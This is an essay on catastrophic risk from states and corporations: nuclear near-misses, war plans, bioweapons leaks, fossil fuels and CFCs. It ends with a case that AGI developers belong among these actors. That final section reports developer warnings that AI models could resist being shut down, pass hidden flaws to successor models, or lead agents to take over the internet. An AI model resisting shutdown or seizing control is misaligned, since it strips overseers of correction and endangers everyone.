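Those involved remembered the odds differently. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. In her 1959 account, the calculated chance was slightly lower. But Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said that the physicist Emil Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible", according to a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314 on Physics Forums.

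Taken literally, Compton's figure implies that the test's expected death toll was about 7,000 in a world of 2.3 billion people, excluding future generations. But probably no one could have calculated such a figure. The physics gave a yes or no answer, and the uncertainty was whether the physicists had made a mistake.

### The Castle Bravo error

American weapons scientists seriously underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb they tested at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. They expected about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, and got 15. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data (2013), gives 6 megatons as the maximum they had predicted. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that they had not realised how much energy part of the fusion fuel would contribute.

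The explosion also spread far more fallout than planned. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, describes the consequences in *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The authorities evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders but took two days to reach the people of Rongelap and Utirik, on whom large amounts of radioactive debris had already fallen. Fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen, whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area. The US Navy had set the size of that area to keep spies away, without considering health. One of the fishermen died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse.

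In *The precipice*, Ord compares this error with the ignition calculation. Physicists got one of these two major thermonuclear calculations right and the other wrong. He does not conclude that ignition was as likely as not, and the 1946 report assumed the worst wherever the physics was uncertain, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo assumed that part of their fuel would do little. Still, the comparison shows that nobody should have trusted odds of three in a million, because the chance that competent scientists had overlooked something was surely higher.

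After the test, Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to nuclear testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, rejected the idea within weeks. They believed that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up. The two countries did not agree to stop testing in the atmosphere until 1963.

### Arsenals and war plans

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen to about 12,187 by the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Most of the fall came in the 1990s. The United States and Russia still own about 86 per cent of the total.

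The number of usable nuclear warheads has started to rise again. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that armed forces hold about 9,745 warheads for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and keep between 2,100 and 2,200 of them on high alert. The overall total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads. New START, the last treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

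US planners intended to use a large part of this arsenal at once. In 1960, they combined the armed services' separate plans into the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). In June 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Joint Chiefs estimated how many people it would kill. An attack by the full force would have hit China as well as the Soviet Union, even in a war that began over Berlin. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives the estimated deaths from such an attack: 108 million in the Soviet Union (about half its population), 104 million in China and 2.6 million in Poland.

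The toll was so high partly because planners assigned several weapons to some targets, wanting to be 95 per cent sure of destroying every one that directly threatened the United States. The National Security Archive reports, from other declassified papers, that a Russian city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton weapons, although a single 20-kiloton bomb had devastated Nagasaki. The full force would have struck 295 cities. Yet the Joint Chiefs expected that even a surprise first strike would severely damage only 42 per cent of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces, leaving many available for retaliation.

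The Soviet and Chinese deaths together come to 212 million, about 7 per cent of the people then alive. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the Pentagon, later wrote that the Joint Chiefs had given the White House a figure of roughly 600 million. Burr (2023) notes that nobody has found the document, though many Pentagon records from the period remain unprocessed. The 212 million figure is probably an underestimate, since planners usually measured destruction by blast. A similar study in 1969 acknowledged leaving out radiation and mass fires, which would have killed many more.

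None of these planners would have pressed Torres's doomsday button, and some of the most senior people involved disliked the plan. President Eisenhower reportedly said it frightened the devil out of him, and top commanders called it a hazard to their own side. Richard Nixon ordered smaller options in 1974, and later presidents tried to reduce civilian deaths, but Burr finds that the options still required many weapons in the 1980s. For decades, then, leaders who did not want to kill on this scale could not get a plan that avoided it.

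### Deaths from nuclear winter

The official estimates also left out nuclear winter, which scientists have warned about since the early 1980s. Burr cites a projection of 5 billion deaths from a 2022 paper by Lili Xia and colleagues in *Nature Food*.

In the largest scenario studied by Xia and colleagues, the United States, Russia and their allies explode 4,400 nuclear weapons, killing 360 million people directly and putting 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The researchers used a climate model to estimate how much the soot would cool and darken the Earth, then used crop and fishery models to estimate how much food would remain. Assuming that countries stopped trading food, they calculated that more than 5 billion people would die within two years. In their worst case for a war between India and Pakistan, more than 2 billion would die, which means that states much weaker than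 superpowers can now cause a global catastrophe.

Critics mainly dispute the amount of soot. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated fires from a small war between India and Pakistan. They found that most of the soot would stay low in the atmosphere, where rain would soon wash it out. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and colleagues replied that Reisner's team had modelled an area with too little to burn, which produced a weak fire. The bombings of 1945 don't settle the matter, because Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not.

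The estimate of deaths also depends on how people respond. Some trade would probably continue, and people could turn to unusual foods, and either would save lives. But shortages of fuel and fertiliser would cause deaths that the models do not include. The figure of 5 billion is therefore better read as a possible outcome if the fires are large and cooperation fails than as a forecast. Even then, about 3 billion people would survive, so the estimate describes a global catastrophe but not extinction.

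### The submarine B-59, 1962

In October 1962, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The crews endured extreme heat and repeated breakdowns, according to the National Security Archive (2012). On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, US ships and aircraft were pursuing one of them, B-59, when its batteries ran down and it had to surface.

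The National Security Archive (2022) reconstructs what happened next. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. Searchlights blinded them, aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres overhead, and cannon fire landed around the boat. Savitsky thought war had begun. He ordered the crew to make an urgent dive and prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him. Nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

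This version comes mainly from a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. Three men who served on B-59 supported parts of it, but none of them had seen the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had seen it, but in his only known public account, in 1997, he avoided the subject of the nuclear torpedo. He said only that a captain in that position might have dived by instinct and then used his weapons, and did not mention his own part in preventing it. The commanders' report to Moscow, drafted in December 1962, does not mention the incident.

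There is therefore better evidence that Savitsky panicked than that he was about to fire. If he had fired, the Americans would still have had to decide how to respond. They didn't know about the incident and would have had little time to learn that one frightened captain had acted alone. The blocked stairway, which was luck, may have mattered as much as Arkhipov's judgement.

### The 1979 training tape

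On 9 November 1979, computers put a false warning of a mass Soviet attack on screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack was running as a test, and its output somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive describes as a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Officers then checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles.

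Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that this was reassuring. In his memo, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), he wrote that officers had noticed inconsistencies within a minute and judged the alarm false in less than six. No nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Brown admitted mistakes but thought the system had enabled human judgement to override the computers.

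A later National Security Archive release is less comforting. According to its headline, eight minutes after the warning NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Accounts also differ on the date of the most famous part of the story, in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke to a call reporting about 250 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and he was about to ring the president when a third told him that other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, tells the story in a memoir. The National Security Archive places it in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980.

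The June alarm is a useful test of Brown's confidence because the military had had seven months to learn from the first one. Pavel Podvig, an expert on nuclear forces, reconstructs it in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). A faulty chip, worth less than 50 cents, inserted the number 2 into messages that were supposed to report zero missiles. Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD announced within about three minutes that no sensor had detected anything. Twenty-one minutes after that, a duty officer raised the alert level, although every command post already believed the data were false. The incident lasted 33 minutes.

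NORAD then returned its computers to the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault. Three days later the false missiles reappeared, and the crews started their engines again. Podvig concludes that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little, because operators follow checklists written by others who assumed an attack could come at any minute. In Brown's favour, starting the engines was easy to reverse, and nobody in either year came close to ordering a launch.

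### Petrov and the satellites, 1983

The best-known false alarm happened on the Soviet side on the night of 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that relations between the superpowers were very tense and that the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Shortly after midnight, Soviet satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered their sensors.

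Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he also distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radar, which Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* describes as more reliable, showed nothing unusual.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself, although many accounts credit him with saving the world. His job was to report to superiors, who would have passed the warning to the Soviet leaders. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, believed that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig disagrees, arguing that Soviet forces were organised to absorb an attack before striking back, so a mistaken warning would not have led straight to a launch. If Podvig is right, Petrov's decision prevented a dangerous scare but probably not a war.

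### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

The fourth alarm came after the Cold War, from radar that was working correctly. *Nuclear Close Calls* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) describes how scientists at Norway's Andøya range launched a four-stage research rocket in January 1995, in a joint project with the United States. They had notified thirty countries, including Russia, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile.

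President Boris Yeltsin activated his "nuclear keys" for the first time, and submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation, according to EUCOM, the US military's European command. Yeltsin reportedly had ten minutes to decide. Observers soon saw that the rocket was flying away from Russia, and the alert ended.

Assessments of the danger in 1995 differ widely. Russia Matters cites Podvig and others, who think people have seriously exaggerated it, and a US expert who wrote in 2013 that a global nuclear war had almost started by mistake. EUCOM's history mostly supports the sceptics, reporting a general consensus that Yeltsin saw no basis for an attack. Chatham House chose the 1983 and 1995 alarms as case studies partly to compare how the security environment affects decisions during such alarms. The calm political climate probably helped in 1995, when few people in Moscow expected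 an American attack.

### Soviet biological weapons and the Sverdlovsk leak

Nuclear weapons at least stayed under guard. The record of state biology includes one certain leak and possibly a pandemic.

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. In 1972, it joined the Soviet Union and Britain in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling them but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said the whole programme had employed about 60,000 people and had prepared smallpox for use as a weapon. Other defectors and later Russian admissions confirm that the programme was very large, though some of Alibek's details come only from him. Aum Shinrikyo's attempt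 to make biological weapons was tiny by comparison.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the local Communist Party leader at the time, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. The death toll stayed fairly low partly because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. A leak of a contagious disease from the same military programme could have been far worse, and official secrecy would have made it harder to contain.

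### The 1977 influenza

H1N1 influenza disappeared from humans in 1957 and returned in 1977. China detected it that May, and by November it had reached the Soviet Union, from which it spread around the world. It mostly infected people under about 26, because older people had been exposed to similar strains before. A common estimate is that it killed 700,000 people.

The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Because influenza mutates constantly as it passes between hosts, this similarity counts against the idea that the virus had been circulating unnoticed in people or animals. It might have survived frozen in nature, but most researchers think it had been in a laboratory freezer.

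No document has settled how it got out, but there are three main explanations. Laboratory workers could have infected themselves by accident. A vaccine trial could have used live virus that was not weak enough, which Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall favoured as the explanation in a 2015 paper in *mBio*. A Chinese scientist had reportedly told an American colleague that the outbreak came from vaccine trials on military recruits. The third explanation is a deliberate release, but the illness was mild and few people find this plausible.

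This is probably the laboratory mistake behind Torres's remark about the 2009 swine flu, although the 2009 virus came mainly from pigs. If either of the first two explanations is right, people working in state institutions started a pandemic while trying to study or prevent disease, without anyone needing to want a weapon.

### The case in favour of the superpowers

The same two governments also led one of the most successful efforts ever to save lives. In 1958, the Soviet Union proposed that the world eradicate smallpox. It later donated huge quantities of vaccine, and the United States contributed money and expertise. The World Health Organization declared the disease gone in 1980. Smallpox had killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than the Joint Chiefs had expected their war plan to kill. No corporation or small group could have organised the campaign.

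The superpowers also limited some of the dangers they had created. They stopped atmospheric tests, agreed to discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and eventually cut the world's warheads by more than 80 per cent. These agreements deserve some credit, but the largest cuts came after the Cold War, when the two sides had less reason to keep the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no provision for routine inspections, did not stop the Soviet Union from continuing its weapons programme after signing.

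The most important argument is that nuclear deterrence may have prevented a third world war. The two world wars began within 25 years of each other, and the great powers have not fought a comparable war since 1945. Burr reports that presidents and their advisers became strongly averse to using nuclear weapons. Others attribute the peace to memories of the Second World War, or to trade and satisfaction with existing borders, and we cannot test what would have happened without nuclear weapons.

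Even if deterrence prevented a war, it may not have been worth the risk. The Second World War killed about 70 million people. If a full nuclear war would have killed the 212 million in the Joint Chiefs' estimate, preventing one such conventional war would justify a nuclear risk of up to 33 per cent over the whole period. If it would have killed 5 billion, the acceptable risk would be only 1.4 per cent. These sums count only deaths, and the Cold War world had fewer people than in Xia's model. Even so, the case for deterrence depends heavily on how bad nuclear winter would be.

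Defenders can also point out that each near miss ended safely, usually because a second source of information contradicted the first. False alarms were routine. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them. In 1979 and 1980, US command centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 conference calls a year about possible missile launches, of which fewer than 100 concerned an apparent threat to North America.

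Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, answers that the outcome depended on circumstances the safeguards did not control. If a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, officers might have gone much further. An episode a month before the November alarm supports him. One of three West Coast radars indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile was heading for the sea off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, described wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track, but might have been less willing to wait in a crisis.

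### What a clean record can show

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so the two largest nuclear powers have gone 77 years without fighting a nuclear war. This suggests that the danger is not extremely high, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war is p every year, independent of other years, the probability of 77 years without one is (1 − p)⁷⁷.

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
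|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 4% | 4% | 98% |

The record counts strongly against an annual chance of 4 per cent or more. It hardly distinguishes between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, because 77 peaceful years are only twice as likely under the lower figure, yet these two figures imply very different risks over the next century. The chance has varied from year to year and was presumably much higher in October 1962 than in January 1995, so the record can at best help estimate an average.

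The record is even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. Any historian alive to study the past will find that humanity survived, however great the danger was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010, and philosophers disagree about how far to correct for it. The effect matters less for nuclear war, which would probably leave many survivors to record it.

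Even with near misses as extra data, the risk of war is hard to estimate. An analyst could multiply the frequency of alarms by the chance that an alarm leads to war, but that chance is disputed. Seven alarms without a war are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent standard, with a chance of up to about 35 per cent per alarm. The frequency of alarms is uncertain too. NORAD told Senate investigators that its computers and communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year, but it kept no record of these failures before June 1980.

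## The case for fearing corporations: fossil fuels, CFCs and concealed risks

Companies have endangered the whole planet by selling useful products. Burning coal, oil and gas warms the climate. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans, thinned the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Customers wanted these products, so the harm required no secret programme or war plan.

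### Kemp's "agents of doom"

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has made the fullest case for blaming powerful institutions. In *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse, Kemp (2025) uses "Goliath" to mean a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. He calls the modern institutions that endanger everyone "agents of doom", which he defines in an interview in Parr (2025), *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, as "large, psychopathic corporations and groups which produce global catastrophic risk". His examples are the fossil fuel industry, the military-industrial complex that maintains nuclear arsenals, and the big technology companies that build AI.

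Kemp argues that these institutions are few, that they keep the gains while everyone shares the harm, and that they use their power to hide the risk. He concludes that "humanity" is the wrong culprit. He regards this as hopeful, because a few institutions should be easier to change than 8 billion people.

"Psychopathic" is the least useful part of the definition. Kemp thinks ruthless people are over-represented among leaders, but the argument does not depend on this. FJehn, who summarises Kemp's case, thinks profit and competition are enough to make these institutions accept the danger.

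The future harm from fossil fuels is uncertain. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, says nobody knows whether climate change could lead to extinction, and dismisses Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe as largely baseless. But fossil fuels already kill people through air pollution. Kemp cites an estimate of 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. A 2023 *BMJ* study estimated about 5 million deaths a year. Even at that rate, the toll would pass the Second World War's 70 million dead in 14 years.

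### Who produces the emissions

The best evidence that production is concentrated comes from Carbon Majors, a database that the researcher Richard Heede first released in 2013. It uses each company's fuel production to estimate the carbon dioxide released when customers burn the fuel, and adds emissions from the company's own operations, such as gas leaks and flaring. It also covers cement. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* links just 32 companies to more than half of the world's fossil fuel and cement emissions of carbon dioxide in 2024. Five years earlier, it took 38 companies to reach half. The 178 producers in the database account for 70 per cent of all such emissions since 1750.

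*Las emisiones pasadas de los 178 mayores productores de petróleo, gas, carbón* (Villellas, 2026) reports a *PLOS Climate* study which found that the 178 producers' past emissions will still be adding 0.31 to 0.45 °C to global temperatures in 2500.

The numbers support Kemp's point about concentration, but they are weak evidence against private corporations in particular, because governments own 16 of the 20 largest producers, including all of the top ten.

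| Type of producer | Share of emissions, 2024 | Share since 1750 |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 53.4% | 31.0% |
| States producing directly, mostly coal | 2.6% | 14.8% |
| Investor-owned companies | 23.7% | 24.1% |
| Producers outside the database | about 20% | about 30% |

The former Soviet Union has the largest share since 1750, at 6.5 per cent. ExxonMobil accounts for 2.8 per cent over the same period and 1.6 per cent in 2024, when Saudi Aramco's share was 4.3 per cent. A state-owned oil company can be a business, a source of public revenue and an arm of foreign policy at once, so it is often impossible to say whether a company or a government is responsible. At the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but major producing countries blocked it. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions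 in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that countries opposed to the plan controlled 17 of the 20 largest emitters.

Production is also much less concentrated than nuclear weapons, most of which belong to two governments. Some of the recent concentration comes from mergers, because the database assigns an acquired company's past production to its new owner.

### The buyers' share

Counting emissions by producer leaves out the people who buy the fuel, although nearly 90 per cent of the emissions that InfluenceMap tracks come from customers burning what the companies sold. An analyst could correctly assign the same tonne of carbon dioxide to the company that mined the coal, the power station that burned it or the household that used the electricity, and each choice would produce a different list of culprits.

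Darren Woods, ExxonMobil's chief executive, has said that oil is "in great demand" and will remain so for decades. His point has some merit, because if ExxonMobil had stopped producing in 2024, rivals would have supplied some of its customers, and world emissions would have fallen by less than the company's 1.6 per cent share.

Kemp replies with figures on consumption, which is also very unequal. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest 1 per cent were responsible for 15 per cent of emissions and the richest 10 per cent for 52 per cent. But 10 per cent of the world's population in those years was more than half a billion people, including much of the middle class in rich countries, which is hardly a small, secretive group. The same problem affects Kemp's observation that ten national emitters account for over three quarters of historical emissions, since a country's total includes what all its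 citizens burn.

Kemp also told the environmental news site Mongabay that the idea that everyone is to blame for climate change was a myth created by a public relations firm for BP in 2004. BP had an obvious interest in spreading the idea, which is a good reason to distrust its motives, but the idea may still be partly true.

The claim that the gains are private while the harm is shared also needs qualifying. Shareholders receive the profits, but customers get heat, transport and electricity, and state-owned producers help pay for schools and hospitals. A stronger argument is that much of the harm falls on people who received little of the benefit, including those not yet born. Kemp cites an estimate that the health costs of coal power in the United States are between 0.8 and 5.6 times the value it adds to the economy. Even before climate damage is counted, then, the result for the country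 ranges from roughly breaking even to a large loss, even if the companies make a profit.

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon began to study carbon dioxide seriously in the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested how good its research was. They collected all the available warming projections that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, had documented between 1977 and 2003 in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Some projections came from the company's own models, and others were outside projections that its scientists had reported.

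The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed. A second test allowed for differences between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and those that occurred, so that a sound climate model would not fail because of a bad guess about fuel use. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. The average projected warming was 0.20 °C per decade, about the same as in independent academic and government models. The projections' average skill score was between 67 and 75 per cent, where 100 is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than predicting no change.

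In a conference summary of the same work, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) add that the company's scientists correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and made a reasonable estimate of how much carbon people could emit while keeping warming below 2 °C.

The company's public statements were very different. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* describes advertisements in major publications suggesting that scientists were divided and understood the climate poorly. In 2017, Supran and Oreskes compared these advertisements with the company's other documents. About 80 per cent of the internal documents that took a position acknowledged that people were warming the planet. Of the advertisements, 12 per cent acknowledged it and 81 per cent expressed doubt.

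ExxonMobil rejects the accusation and says its understanding developed along with that of other scientists. It also objected that Mobil, a separate company until 1999, had placed many of the advertisements, while Exxon had done most of the early research. Supran and Oreskes later analysed the companies separately and found that each had misled the public. The 2023 study received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has campaigned against ExxonMobil. That funding is a reason to treat the study's claims about the company's motives with care, but it matters less for the accuracy of the forecasts, which anyone can compare with the temperature record.

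The study only partly supports the claim that the industry hid the risk. Five of the twelve documents were published papers, and the company's models were about as good as the public ones, so governments could have learned almost everything important without seeing Exxon's files. Scientific advisers had warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, and in 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling its concentration in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. Although Exxon could not keep the danger secret, it could persuade people that the published science was too uncertain to act on.

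Kemp blames the delay in climate action primarily on the fossil fuel industry and the wealthy people who benefit from it, and describes Exxon coordinating efforts across the industry since the 1980s to discredit the science and stop international climate policy. Nobody can say precisely how much delay these efforts caused. But voters in many countries have opposed higher fuel taxes, and much of the growth in emissions since 2000 has come from China, whose government chose coal without persuasion from American advertising.

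Kemp would give a jury of ordinary citizens a veto over company boards. He doubts that such a jury would have let oil companies bury their research and run disinformation campaigns. He is probably right, but a jury would have found it much harder to decide how quickly to stop selling oil.

### CFCs and the hole in the ozone layer

CFCs began as a safety measure. Early refrigerators used gases that could poison people or catch fire, and in 1928 the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed a replacement that did neither. CFCs barely react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen but also meant they lasted for decades in the air.

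In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it and can react with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, causing skin cancer and damaging crops and sea life.

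The industry disputed the theory. DuPont, the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world's CFC output, argued that nobody had yet detected any ozone loss. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. American consumers were already abandoning the spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes but cut back the research around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. Meanwhile, companies sold more CFCs for refrigeration, foam and cleaning electronics.

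In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s. Nobody had predicted a loss that large. NASA's satellites had measured it too, but software had flagged the lowest readings as possible errors.

The industry's position changed in stages. In 1986, the main American lobby group for CFC producers and users accepted international limits on growth, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. They signed before scientists published the aircraft measurements that convinced most researchers that chlorine was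 causing the ozone hole.

DuPont still resisted a complete ban. On 4 March 1988, its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern hemisphere, and on 24 March the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments later tightened the treaty, and industrial countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

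NASA scientists estimated in 2009 that without controls, about two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. According to the United Nations' 2022 assessment, ozone should instead return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

CFCs fit Kemp's first claim better than fossil fuels do, because a few chemical companies made most of the supply. His claim about concealment fits CFCs less well, because university chemists identified and published the danger, and the industry argued against them in public. The industry's delay of more than a decade was still serious, because CFCs released in those years stayed in the air long afterwards.

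### Why the two cases ended differently

Neither industry wanted to damage the planet, and both resisted the evidence that they were doing so. The most important difference was what they stood to lose. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell the replacements, often at higher prices. Oil and gas are almost all of ExxonMobil's business. An oil company can invest in solar power, but it has no special advantage in making panels, and solar power needs no fuel that the company could sell.

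International rules also suited DuPont. American producers had already lost most of their aerosol market, while their European competitors had not, and a treaty would bind them all. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay to phase out CFCs. Climate agreements have also offered money, but they have no comparable trade penalty. Many of the governments negotiating them also own the fossil fuel companies they would have to restrict.

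Customers hardly noticed the end of CFCs, because refrigerators still worked and people could buy roll-on deodorant. But fossil fuels provide about four fifths of the world's energy, and replacing them means rebuilding power stations, vehicles, steelworks and heating systems. The concentration that Kemp finds hopeful therefore helps most when producers have other products to sell and customers can buy alternatives.

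The second condition is becoming easier to meet. Kemp notes that cheaper renewable energy has made the worst emissions scenario increasingly unlikely. Christiana Figueres, a former head of the UN climate body, said in a press statement quoted by Inside Climate News that clean energy and electrification already attract nearly twice as much investment as fossil fuels. But two thirds of the larger producers in the Carbon Majors database increased their emissions in 2024.

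## The case that AGI developers now belong among these actors

The oil industry and the makers of CFCs played down the dangers of their products. The companies building AGI have done nearly the opposite. Their leaders have warned in essays, public statements and securities filings that the technology could cause a worldwide catastrophe, and they are building it anyway. Much of the case against them therefore comes from their own documents. It has four steps:

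1. The companies are building something that their own leaders say could be catastrophic.
2. They carry on because they believe a rival would build it if they stopped.
3. A handful of people make the decisions.
4. Outside checks on those people are weak.

If all four are true, AGI developers resemble the superpowers on Turchin's map, which endanger everyone without wanting to kill anyone. The possible harms include an AI that acts against its makers and AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and seizures of political power, all of which depend on people first deciding to build the system.

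The best evidence concerns Anthropic, which filed a 335-page prospectus on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. What is true of Anthropic may not be true of other developers.

### The leaders' own warnings

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company warned that people could use its models to develop weapons, and that the models could resist being shut down. It also uses AI to help build new AI, and flaws could pass unnoticed from one model to the next. By comparison, the rocket and AI company SpaceX listed only 38 pages of risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

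This is weaker evidence than it looks. American companies must disclose whatever might hurt their shareholders, and warning of a danger makes a company harder to sue for hiding it, so lawyers have good reason to include everything. Anthropic's warning also applied only to AI systems that people develop or operate without enough safeguards.

Amodei's January 2026 essay is better evidence because no law required him to write it. He calls losing human control over AI a real risk but not an inevitable one, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if people act carefully. By September he was warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

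Other developers' leaders have said similar things. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2026, Fortune reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had warned that humanity may lose control.

Sceptics reply that talk of danger is good marketing because it makes the product sound very powerful. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement". Developers do have this incentive, but a warning that helps sales can still be true. The warnings also work against developers by inviting regulation, and they could help people who sue. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and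 other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

The marketing objection shows that the leaders' statements cannot settle how large the danger is. But the statements are good evidence that the companies cannot later claim nobody told them about it. Amodei's expectations are public, while Exxon's managers had to learn what their scientists expected from internal memos.

### Rivals, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon

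Amodei says he continues to build powerful AI because stopping would achieve little. If one company stopped, he argues, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He sees no way to persuade those countries to stop, given how much money and military power is at stake. He would prefer to deny them advanced chips for a few years, to give the democracies time to build more carefully while staying ahead.

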